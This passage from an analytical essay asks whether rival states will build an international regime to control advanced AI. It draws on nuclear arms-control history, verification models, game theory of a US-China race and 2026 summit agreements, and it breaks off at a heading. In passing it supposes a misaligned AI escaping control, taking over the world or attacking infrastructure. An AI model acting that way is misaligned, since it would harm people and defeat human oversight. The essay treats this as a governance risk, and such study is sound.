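Competition can still favour larger units. Suppose that states A and B are at peace, and C threatens only B. A has good reason to help B, because otherwise it may end up with a hostile neighbour. Wendt infers that states which form such bonds will survive more often than those that don't. But once A, B and C have all joined, they have no rival left to give them a reason to stay together. Wendt suggests that the memory of past wars could give them a reason instead, although memories fade.

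Bostrom says one reason to want competition between countries to continue is that it helps correct their mistakes. When a country adopts a ruinous economic system, others overtake it, and its people can emigrate or learn from more successful societies. A bad singleton would have no rivals to correct it, and its mistakes would harm the whole civilisation at once.

The view that competition sustains anarchy is a strong argument against the claim that a world state must come, but a weaker one against Deudney, because anarchy can last for centuries and still end in disaster. Natural selection depends on some individuals surviving while many others fail, but a nuclear war could destroy careful states along with reckless ones. If competition did rule out every kind of regime, and the danger from AI persisted, we should conclude that humanity won't survive.

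### Comparing the predictions

Wendt's and Bostrom's predictions are unconditional, while those of Russell, Deudney, and Scher and Thiergart apply only if there is no catastrophe. The predictions also differ in how they could be proved wrong.

| Who | What is supposed to come | When | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | World government, by agreement or after a war | "In time" | Extinction, or a very long future without one |
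| Russell | World government, unless humanity is extinct or in barbarism | By 2000 | Reaching 2000 with none of the three |
| Deudney | An exit from anarchy, unless there is a catastrophic war | No date | A very long peace between sovereign nuclear powers |
| Wendt | World state | Perhaps 100 to 200 years | A lasting federation whose members are content to stay sovereign |
| Bostrom | Singleton | "Eventually" | Extinction before one forms, or permanently independent space colonies |
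| Scher and Thiergart | International regime on AI, unless there is a catastrophe | No date | Long survival with powerful AI and no regime |

Bostrom's hypothesis looks similar to Scher and Thiergart's claim but gives it the least support. A misaligned AI that took over the world and killed everyone could be a singleton, which would make his hypothesis true even though no humans survived. A world can also have a good AI regime without a singleton.

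Wendt gives the most detailed mechanism, but he allows for so many setbacks that almost nothing in the next few decades could refute his theory. In 2015 he cited the growing unity of Europe as evidence, and the next year Britain voted to leave the European Union. The vote is compatible with his theory, which allows for setbacks before further progress. He proposes testing the theory against the histories of existing states and with computer simulations, but admits that neither would be decisive.

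Russell's prediction is the most useful precedent, because it has the same form as Scher and Thiergart's and it failed. He may have been right about the danger but expected the outcome too soon. If the yearly risk of nuclear catastrophe was 5%, the chance of getting from 1950 to 2000 without one was only about 8%. If it was 1%, the chance was about 61%. Surviving is therefore good evidence against a 5% yearly risk but poor evidence that the risk was negligible. Deudney adds that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 came much closer to nuclear use than people knew at the time, and that luck was central to avoiding it.

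The other explanation is that Russell left out a possible outcome. Rival states deterred each other for decades and agreed to some limits on their weapons, without uniting or destroying themselves. Scher and Thiergart's prediction allows for part of this, because agreed limits can count as a regime, though deterrence alone or decades of good luck would not. If Russell had predicted only a nuclear regime by 2000, he would arguably have been right.

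## What the record of arms control shows

Nuclear weapons are the closest historical test of Scher and Thiergart's claim. Governments understood almost at once that these weapons could ruin civilisation, and for a few years they seriously discussed handing the technology to an international authority. Eighty years later, no such authority exists and nine states have nuclear weapons, but nobody has used one in war since August 1945.

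### The plan for an atomic authority

In January 1946 James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal how the world could control atomic energy. Experts led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did most of the work and finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in March. The experts assumed that inspections alone would not be enough (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). According to *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024), the experts also feared endless disputes over which uses of nuclear science were acceptable.

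The experts therefore wanted a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's uranium and thorium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could keep power stations, which the authority would license and supply with fuel. It would spread its own plants among several countries, so that none would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. The joint AI monopoly that Hausenloy and colleagues propose has much the same design.

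President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. In June 1946 Baruch told the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). The experts had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted violators punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, with no Security Council veto over the punishment.

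Baruch also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. The cards were American ignorance of Soviet research and of Soviet uranium reserves.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. All states would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each would punish violations under its own laws. Historians believe that the Soviet Union never expected the United States to agree. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The blog post *you need to know about the baruch plan* reports that the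 haggling continued until the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, and that the commission ended in 1952.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Any plan had to proceed in stages, and each stage would have favoured one side. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have looked to the Soviets like preparation for an attack. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, partly because they believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb and doesn't seem to have feared an arms race.

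Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer thinking or better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Success might have required Stalin's death in 1945, rough equality in weapons between the United States and the Soviet Union, or leaders who worried far more about the long term. Still, within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the only nuclear power, had officially proposed giving up its bombs, which shows how quickly a radical idea can become policy. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. So it is better evidence about the obstacles to such plans than about how often they fail.

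### The partial regime that followed

Governments eventually built something much weaker. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites but doesn't own them. Under the NPT of 1968, five states kept their nuclear weapons, and the other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a great-power solution, because the strictest rules apply to everyone else. Even those rules have gaps, and South Africa built nuclear weapons without being caught.

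The United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals through separate treaties. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced limits in 1972, which each side checked by satellite. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 added on-site inspections, and New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side up to 18 a year. Emery-Xu and colleagues think both sides accepted these limits because they could already retaliate after any attack, so a few hundred more warheads would have added little.

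Most of this structure is now gone. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three abandoned treaties, on intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe. The United States and Russia extended New START for five years in February 2021, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The NPT and the IAEA are still in place.

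### Deterrence, luck and the evidence of survivors

One reading of this history is that danger did produce a regime. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* takes SALT as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of existential importance. The NPT also had effects. The superpowers made non-proliferation central to their foreign policy, protecting states that complied and threatening those that didn't. There are now nine nuclear states, while President Kennedy had feared there would be 15 to 25 by the 1970s.

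The other reading is that humanity survived because of deterrence and luck. The dates support this, at least for the early decades. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. The Cuban Missile Crisis came in 1962, six years before the NPT and ten before SALT I, so the arms control regime can't explain why humanity survived it. The regime may well have made later decades safer by keeping the number of nuclear states down, since each additional one is another government that could blunder into a war.

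Long survival is also less reassuring than it seems. If two rivals had the bomb from 1949 in each of 1,000 worlds, and the risk of nuclear war was 1% a year, about 460 of those worlds would reach 2026 without one. If the risk was 0.1% a year, about 925 would. In either case, historians in the surviving worlds could write that deterrence had worked for 77 years.

If a nuclear war would leave some people alive, 77 years of peace is evidence for the lower risk, because peaceful histories are twice as common at that risk. But if a war would kill everybody, anyone able to look back would find a peaceful past whatever the risk had been, so they can't simply count the quiet years as evidence of safety. Philosophers disagree about whether the fact that anyone is alive to ask should itself count in favour of the lower risk.

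A nuclear war would probably leave many survivors, so the decades without one are some evidence against a very high risk. Decades of survival with powerful AI would be harder to interpret, because an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no one to observe it.

Near misses are more useful because people survive to report them. Several times during the Cold War, a technical fault or human error falsely suggested an imminent attack. These false alarms show that the risk was real, but in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger finds it far from obvious that they made governments much more open to arms control. This counts somewhat against Scher and Thiergart's Story 1, in which a single AI accident is enough to bring two rivals to an agreement.

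### Why arms control is so rare

Arms races are puzzling because both sides pay for weapons that may leave neither stronger, when they could save the money by agreeing to keep the arsenals they have. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other would cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this is incomplete, because a state could prove it wasn't cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere. They think a state refuses such inspections because the inspectors would also learn how to defeat it.

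In their model, state B can arm in secret and state A can respond with war or an arms race of its own. B pays a cost k each time it tries to arm, and each try succeeds with probability λ. If a try fails, A detects it with probability τ. S is what the two sides save by avoiding conflict, which is also the most A can offer B for complying. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if the deal broke down, and δ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. B will keep to a deal only if

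δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward B risks losing, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either by detecting a failed attempt or because the arming succeeds. The right side is what B expects to gain by cheating. With invented values of S = 20, G = 50 and k = 1, and ignoring the discount, A must detect at least 11% of failed attempts if B has a 10% chance of success. A has to watch B more closely if B can arm faster, because faster arming raises B's chance of success. If that chance is 30%, A must detect at least 57% of failed attempts.

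That sets a minimum level of monitoring. There is also a maximum, because A may learn so much from inspections that it would do better to attack, or to build exactly the weapons it needs to counter the other side's, than to keep the deal. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If inspections revealed only whether the other side was complying, there would be no maximum, and the model implies that the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

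Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and checking compliance would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its own stocks were. The head of its navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop trusting British promises of protection if it found out.

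Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion in 2003. The inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question staff of the office that hid his weapons programmes, but he lived in those palaces and the same office protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was encouraging coups against him. American officials mostly took his refusals as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

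The Cold War is the best comparison because the two sides at first failed to agree on limits to their nuclear arsenals and later succeeded. A proposal to freeze the arsenals failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded once each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. In the early 1980s the Americans proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. The 1987 treaty instead gave inspectors limited access. At one missile factory, they used a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

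The three rivalries account for nearly 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. The trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending, since the states had other reasons to arm, and Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves. But the same problem appears with battleships, germ weapons and nuclear missiles, so it is hard to dismiss. The 1987 treaty shows that better equipment can reduce it.

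The model also assumes that a state that catches another cheating will respond. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States has often overlooked violations to keep negotiations going. If so, even perfect monitoring might not deter cheating.

### Data centres and model weights

Large data centres, like battleships, are hard to hide. Satellites and spies can find most of them because they are huge and use enormous amounts of electricity. Two rivals might therefore be able to limit the number of large sites without letting inspectors in, as the naval powers did with battleships.

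Nobody can see from outside a data centre what its chips are doing. The same building could serve chatbots to millions of people or train a forbidden model. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the general problem that states want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. A ban on all large data centres would be easy to check but extremely expensive. Allowing some uses and not others would be cheaper, but inspectors would have to examine what happens inside.

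Inspections of AI could also give away far more than inspections of missiles, which show a rival where to aim, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has taken the weapon itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues note a similar problem with cyber weapons, which lose most of their value once a rival has a list of them. The people who best understand a country's most advanced AI may also work on its intelligence and military systems, much as Saddam's weapons office also guarded him.

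An AI equivalent of the factory sensor would report only whether a training run was above the agreed limit, without revealing the code, data or weights. Emery-Xu and colleagues see promise in such devices but point out that each side has to understand the device well enough to trust it, and that this knowledge would also help a side that wanted to tamper with it.

Speed makes the problem worse, because other states have to discover and stop a violation before the violator gains a decisive advantage. With battleships they had years, because the ships were slow to build. If AI that automates its own research can become superhuman within months, as Scher and colleagues fear, λ is high and only very close monitoring will be enough. Setting the limit well below the dangerous level would help, because a violator would then have further to go to reach that level.

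### What major powers have given up

Emery-Xu and colleagues searched arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century for precedents for verified limits on AI. They found "no clear example" of great powers accepting restrictions on an important military technology unless it had a substitute. Smaller states have accepted such restrictions, but often because a great power protected them.

The major powers' 1972 ban on developing and producing biological weapons is a weak counterexample, because germs can spread to the attacker's own side and the great powers already had nuclear weapons, which were more reliable. British analysts thought biological weapons would add a "negligible" deterrent to the hydrogen bomb. The ban also has no verification system, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale.

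Chemical weapons are a harder case for Emery-Xu and colleagues. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans an entire class of weapons for great and small powers alike and requires inspections. The United States destroyed the last of its declared stockpile in 2023. The convention shows that major powers will sometimes accept intrusive inspections of a dual-use industry. But gas is of limited use against troops with protective equipment, and those powers had conventional and nuclear alternatives.

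The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 strictly limited defences against nuclear missiles when such defences were expensive and wouldn't have changed the strategic balance. The United States withdrew in 2002, when the technology had begun to look workable. According to Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the Nixon administration negotiated the treaty to get stability and fewer weapons, but also an advantage over the Soviet Union. Mixed motives like these can make a deal easier to reach, though the deal may not last once the advantage is gone.

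The strongest challenge to the finding may be the naval treaties that Coe and Vaynman discuss. In 1922 battleships were a central measure of a great power's strength, and the leading navies still agreed to limit their number, size and guns. The finding's wording partly protects it from such counterexamples, because almost any weapon has some substitute, and a weapon that states have given up will tend to look less important afterwards. Here, cruisers, submarines and aircraft could be called substitutes, and the powers did go on building weapons that the treaties did not limit. A safer claim is that major powers accept limits when they expect to lose little by them.

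Whether AI has a substitute depends on what a regime would ban. Nothing could replace AI in general if it can do most intellectual work. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a future in which developers learn to align one class of systems, and other classes are only slightly more capable. Safe AI would then substitute for dangerous AI, as nuclear weapons did for biological weapons, and a ban on dangerous AI would have good precedents.

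### Problems that never got a treaty

Studies of successful treaties can mislead in the same way as histories written by survivors, because both leave out the failures. In *International Nonregimes*, Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) criticize researchers for looking for the causes of regimes almost entirely in cases where a regime formed. For instance, groups of expert scientists seem essential to environmental treaties if one looks only at the successes, but they were just as active on coral reefs, which have no treaty.

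Dimitrov and colleagues define a nonregime as a policy area with no multilateral agreement to coordinate what states do. They count only areas in which a regime could benefit everyone and something else also favours it, such as public pressure. This leaves out problems that nobody would expect a treaty to solve. States in a nonregime may never seriously try to reach an agreement, may negotiate without success, or may give up and go back to doing nothing.

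The six examples are coral reefs, forests, competition law, information privacy, small arms and tactical (shorter-range) nuclear weapons. Governments had not begun formal negotiations on coral reefs. They had been discussing forests since about 1990, and both supporters and opponents of a treaty helped design a UN forum with no power to make policy. The supporters hoped its failure would prove the need for a treaty.

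In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each promised to cut tactical nuclear weapons, fearing that the Soviet Union might lose control of its weapons as it broke up. They made the promises quickly, but the promises weren't binding, and neither side declared how many weapons it had or let the other check. In 2001, when small arms were killing perhaps half a million people a year, a UN conference produced only a non-binding programme against illegal sales. Several governments wanted to keep exporting weapons or supplying them to friends.

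Some of these cases would count as weak regimes under Krasner's broader definition, since states had shared norms and regular meetings. They show that a weak regime can last for decades without becoming a strong one, and that an obvious danger isn't enough to make governments bind each other. Scientists could document the damage to reefs and forests but not how much of it crossed borders, so governments saw little reason to agree to binding rules. An AI regime could stall for the same reason if states agreed that AI was harmful but not that one country's AI endangered the rest.

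### What base rate the record supports

Nobody has a full list of the dangerous technologies that states might have regulated, so any base rate is rough. The ten below are the main military cases discussed above, plus the Outer Space Treaty, which Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine.

| Technology | What the major powers accepted | Could others check? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1922 | Binding limits | Yes, by spying | Collapsed in the 1930s |
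| Aircraft and armies between the wars | Nothing general | – | Arms race |
| Nuclear weapons in space, 1967 | Ban on placing them there | Yes, space is easy to observe | In force |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Ban | No | In force, with serious violations |
| Missile defence, 1972 | Binding limits | Yes, by satellite | United States left in 2002 |
| Long-range nuclear weapons, from 1972 | Binding limits | Yes, by satellite and later inspection | Last extension ended in 2026 |
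| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Ban | Yes, by inspection | Abandoned |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Parallel promises | No | Never became a treaty |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Ban | Yes, by inspection | In force, with some violations |
| Small arms, 2001 | Non-binding programme | No | Never became a comprehensive treaty |

States reached at least a weak arrangement in nine of the ten cases. In six, they accepted binding limits that others could check. Only two of those six agreements, on chemical weapons and on nuclear weapons in space, are still in force, and neither required the major powers to give up a weapon they relied on. The true rates are probably lower, because cases in which nobody tried to reach an agreement are easy to overlook.

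On this record, a weak AI regime is very likely, and arguably exists already. For a strong and lasting one, about 10% seems a fair starting guess. That is lower than the two in ten that have lasted, because there is no clear precedent for giving up something so valuable. The guess is very uncertain. Perhaps only three of the cases were attempts at broad control of something with no good substitute: nuclear weapons in 1946, and aircraft and armies between the wars. All three failed, but three failures in a row would still happen one time in eight if such attempts succeeded half the time.

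If the chance of a regime is 10%, the conditional claim requires great pessimism about survival without one. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that 70% of worlds with a regime survive. For 95% of surviving worlds to have a regime, fewer than about 0.4% of the worlds without one could survive. However, the claim has no deadline, and the arms control record covers only about a century.

AI differs from these weapons in ways that mostly make a regime harder to achieve. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead its development, it already has great economic value, and its dangers are harder to picture than a ruined city. They also see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having, whereas extra warheads eventually did. But advanced chips come from very few suppliers, and governments can regulate companies more easily than they can restrain each other's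 armies.

The most hopeful difference is that a misaligned AI would threaten the country that built it. A nuclear bomb does nothing until its owner decides to use it, so each side in the Cold War mainly feared the other's weapons. Dangerous AI may be more like a germ weapon, which can kill the people who release it. Governments that believed this would have a selfish reason to hold back, and would give up less by signing a treaty. But some governments will think they can manage the risk, as the Soviet Union apparently did when it kept making germ weapons in secret after signing the ban.

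## How rival states could come to agree

Whether a government holds back depends on what it expects to gain by racing, how likely it thinks it is to lose control of its AI, and what it expects its rival to do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps separate these factors. Suppose that the United States and China can each race towards superintelligence or hold back, and that AI itself poses no danger. Each cell below shows the outcome's value to the United States, then its value to China, using invented numbers.

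| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, each country chooses whether to race or hold back. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by both holding back.

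A promise to hold back is worth little here, because each side gains by breaking it. An agreement works only if a state that breaks it expects to lose more from punishment than the 1 point it gains. If inspectors would catch a violation half the time, the punishment has to take away more than 2 points.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development is plausibly a prisoner's dilemma. A country that races while others hold back may win a decisive lead, and a country that holds back while others race falls behind. Dasdan gives a computer-checked proof that if each country does better by racing whatever the others do, yet all would prefer general restraint, the only stable outcome is for all of them to race. The proof can't show that real governments are in this position, and Dasdan offers only informal arguments that they are.

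### When losing control harms both

Now suppose that a country racing alone has a 30% chance of losing control of its AI, and that the chance rises to 50% if both race, because each cuts corners. If losing control is worth 0 to both countries, racing alone is worth 70% of 4, or 2.8.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0.7, 2.8 |
| **US races** | 2.8, 0.7 | 1, 1 |

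The United States now does best by holding back if China does, but it still does slightly better by racing if China races. Both countries holding back and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and the countries could end up in either. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side is willing to hold back once it is sure that the other will. An agreement has to convince each side that the other is complying, but it no longer has to make cheating unprofitable.

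Researchers disagree about which game AI resembles. Dasdan reports that a formal model by Abraham and colleagues gives a prisoner's dilemma for some parameter values and an assurance game for others, while Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", which is much the same as an assurance game.

With these payoffs, one game becomes the other when the risk of racing alone passes 25%. Many of the experts cited by Scher and colleagues put the chance of extinction lower, at roughly 10%. But the threshold depends on how much worse losing control is than losing the race, which the table sets at only 1 point. If a government values losing control at −16, a risk of just over 5% is enough to change the game.

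Agreement depends on the risk that governments perceive, and both must think it is high enough. If China puts the risk at 30% and the United States puts it at 10%, the United States expects a payoff of 3.6 from racing alone and will race even if it is sure that China won't. The less worried government therefore decides the outcome. Dasdan suspects that leaders may treat falling behind as a certain and immediate disaster but loss of control as a remote possibility, which would push them towards racing.

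States that believed the danger was very high would hold back without an agreement. If a race between two states carried a 70% chance of losing control, joining it would be worth 0.6 to a government and staying out would be worth 0.7, so each would stay out even if the other did not. This is a small point against the conditional claim, because fear alone would keep the world safe. But governments would have to be much more frightened than they now seem to be.

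### When each doubts the other

In the assurance game, with the numbers in the second table, holding back is a government's better choice only if it is more than 60% sure that its rival is holding back too. If racing alone carried a 40% risk and nothing else changed, 40% confidence would be enough. Greater danger therefore reduces the trust that an agreement needs, but not to zero.

Verification can give each state the confidence it lacks that its rival will comply. Inspections may also reveal secrets that a rival could use, as they did in Coe and Vaynman's cases, which limits how much verification states will accept. Still, raising a rival's confidence from 50% to 65% is much easier than detecting every violation, so imperfect monitoring could help a lot in an assurance game but fairly little in a prisoner's dilemma.

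Repetition can also help, because players who meet many times can answer cheating today by refusing to cooperate tomorrow. Dasdan notes that this can sustain cooperation if the players care enough about the future and can detect and punish cheating well enough. It may not work in a race to superintelligence, because a country that gets there first might never face another round.

Governments could partly restore the repetition by dividing a deal into small steps, such as reporting chip purchases for a year before limiting them. Neither side would risk much at any one step. Scher and colleagues propose building up their agreement in stages, which has this advantage as long as cheating at any single step wouldn't give a state a decisive lead.

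### When one side is far ahead

Both tables assume that the rivals are equal. Suppose instead that the United States is so far ahead that it would win any race, and that its lead lets it be careful enough to keep the risk down to 20%. Racing is then worth 3.2 to the United States, more than the 3 it would get from an equal deal, so it faces no dilemma.

A deal is still possible if it is unequal. Suppose the terms give the United States a payoff of 3.5 and China 2.5, for instance by allowing the United States more chips. The United States prefers this to racing, and so does China, which could expect only 0.8 from losing the race. But China would be accepting an American advantage that the United States might later use to break the deal and win.

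Dasdan gives three reasons why even a likely winner should prefer restraint. An AI system that escapes control threatens the country that built it as much as anyone else. No country knows that it will win. And a lead may not last, because rivals can copy, steal or rediscover what the leading country has. Dasdan admits that this argument works only if the risk is large enough to outweigh the benefits of winning and if leaders take that risk into account. He considers the second condition more doubtful.

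The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, also argues that leads in AI disappear quickly. By 2025, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri concludes that governments that give up safety rules to win the race trade lasting protection for a temporary advantage. A shorter lead also makes winning less valuable. If racing alone brings a payoff of 3.5 instead of the 4 in the first table, the risk needed to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game falls from 25% to about 14%.

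Gaps on performance tests may understate a lead, though. If AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could grow much larger, and a government that expects this will value even a short lead highly.

### Harder than past arms control?

Dasdan also compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight points, and judges that cooperation is harder for AI on most of them. Several of the reasons are familiar from past arms control, such as AI's civilian value, its lack of a close substitute and the difficulty of checking what software does. Dasdan adds that chemical weapons carry a strong taboo, whereas a country that leads in AI gains prestige.

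Dasdan says that these are one author's judgements, and some of them could change. Frontier models are still so expensive that very few organisations can build them, which makes AI look more like nuclear weapons than Dasdan's overall verdict suggests. None of the eight points covers whether the technology endangers its owner. The tables show that this danger can change what kind of game the states are playing, so leaving it out may make AI look harder to control than it is.

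Dasdan's point about timing is more worrying, because governments might have to agree on controls for transformative AI before anyone deploys it. They agreed to comprehensive controls on chemical and nuclear weapons only after seeing what the weapons did. The full ban on chemical weapons came 78 years after armies began to use poison gas on a large scale, and the NPT came 23 years after Hiroshima.

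### Agreement after a crisis

Governments could learn from a smaller disaster instead. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), argues that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis has made inaction too damaging.

They think cooperation is close to impossible until then. The United States sees no reason for a treaty restricting an industry it could regulate at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Many other countries care more about getting access to AI than about limiting it. Governments also have less money and expertise than the companies. Industry estimates put the big cloud companies' investment for 2026 at $527 billion, while the European Union set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act.

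A crisis can weaken these barriers for a while. A visible disaster draws public attention to a danger that experts already knew about, and leaders begin to see doing nothing as worse than acting. Officials get emergency powers and can bypass people who would normally block a decision. Governments have little time before attention moves on or the old interests regroup, so they mostly use the institutions and legal powers they already have.

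In the game above, a crisis could also raise both governments' estimates of the risk at the same time. Each would know that the other had seen the same crisis, so it might more readily believe the other's promise to hold back.

Wilkinson and colleagues briefly cite the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. The IAEA helped by giving states a place to negotiate. The agreement is encouraging because the superpowers were still rivals, but neither had to give up a weapon to join the conventions.

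The financial crisis of 2007–08 is the best example here of a shock that led states to cooperate. It destroyed more than $2 trillion in asset values and hit all the major economies at once, so their governments had similar reasons to act together. Regulators understood how bank failures spread and could quickly agree on what was wrong. The G20, a group of large economies, became the main forum for economic policy, and a weak existing body became the Financial Stability Board. Most major financial centres also adopted the Basel III rules, which make banks hold more capital. Poorer countries suffered from the crisis too but had little say in the new rules.

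The WannaCry attack of May 2017 produced much less. The program locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to unlock them. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and the world perhaps $8 billion. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address.

After the WannaCry attack in 2017, Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act. Wilkinson and colleagues say the attack helped clarify that hospitals should be off limits. But states had begun to develop the relevant UN norms by 2015, so WannaCry at most reinforced them.

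### Too small, too late or divisive

WannaCry shows how a crisis can be too small to make rival states agree. An AI accident that costs a few billion dollars might only lead each country to improve its own defences. Like the false nuclear alarms of the Cold War, WannaCry counts somewhat against Story 1.

A large crisis can also divide states. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and estimates of total excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. All countries had an interest in controlling it, yet they argued about where it came from, competed for vaccines and mostly acted alone. Important parts of the pandemic agreement that governments adopted afterwards are missing or non-binding.

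Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it has a clear cause, hurts all the major powers about equally, and occurs in a field that already has trusted experts and working institutions. An AI disaster could easily fail to meet these conditions. If an AI system attacked American power stations, officials might not know whether it had escaped from a laboratory or whether China had sent it. Investigators might need weeks to find out, and China would have little reason to let them search its data centres.

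The crisis may also come too late. An escaped system strong enough to frighten every government might be too strong to stop. Even a disaster people could recover from might come when AI was improving too fast for states to negotiate in time.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that three out of four major AI accidents are survivable and that one in three survivable accidents leads to a strong regime, much as one of the three crises that Wilkinson and colleagues studied in detail led to lasting international rules. The first accident then has a 25% chance of being fatal, a 25% chance of producing a regime and a 50% chance of changing nothing. If accidents kept happening at these odds, catastrophe and a regime would be equally likely in the end. The conditional claim would again be true, but not reassuring, because humanity would have only a 50% chance of surviving.

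Agreement is more likely if governments prepare for it. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements in advance, deciding which dangerous events would trigger them, and building tools to shut models down. They cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits the refrigerants known as HFCs. American-led negotiators had drafted it in full years before there was enough political support to adopt it. For AI, a draft would help most in a crisis serious enough to change minds but slow enough to leave governments time to sign.

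### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

No AI disaster on this scale had happened when the two main rivals began formal talks. President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that he and President Xi agreed that their governments should discuss AI. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* found that both governments claimed the wider summit had achieved stability, but Washington promoted its practical deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

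Each side also distrusted the other's motives. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, and they expected more American restrictions whatever happened. In an assurance game, such suspicion can prevent a deal even when both sides would prefer one.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has two sentences on AI. The governments would set up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

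The American text has nearly the same content but calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Berkowitz reported that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text says "AI" throughout. The difference may only be branding, but an agreement to limit superintelligence would need both governments to mean the same thing by the word.

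The texts also don't define an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had also agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Misuse usually means harm done by people, such as criminals, so this falls short of a promise to limit either government's own AI development.

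The dialogue and the channel are at the weak end of the scale, and they would be most useful in an emergency. If a system escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese servers, a working channel would let Washington explain what had happened before Beijing mistook the attack for an act of war. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which could help in the same way. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some analysts thought working groups like these might make the relationship more durable.

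### Human control and tighter chip rules in the same week

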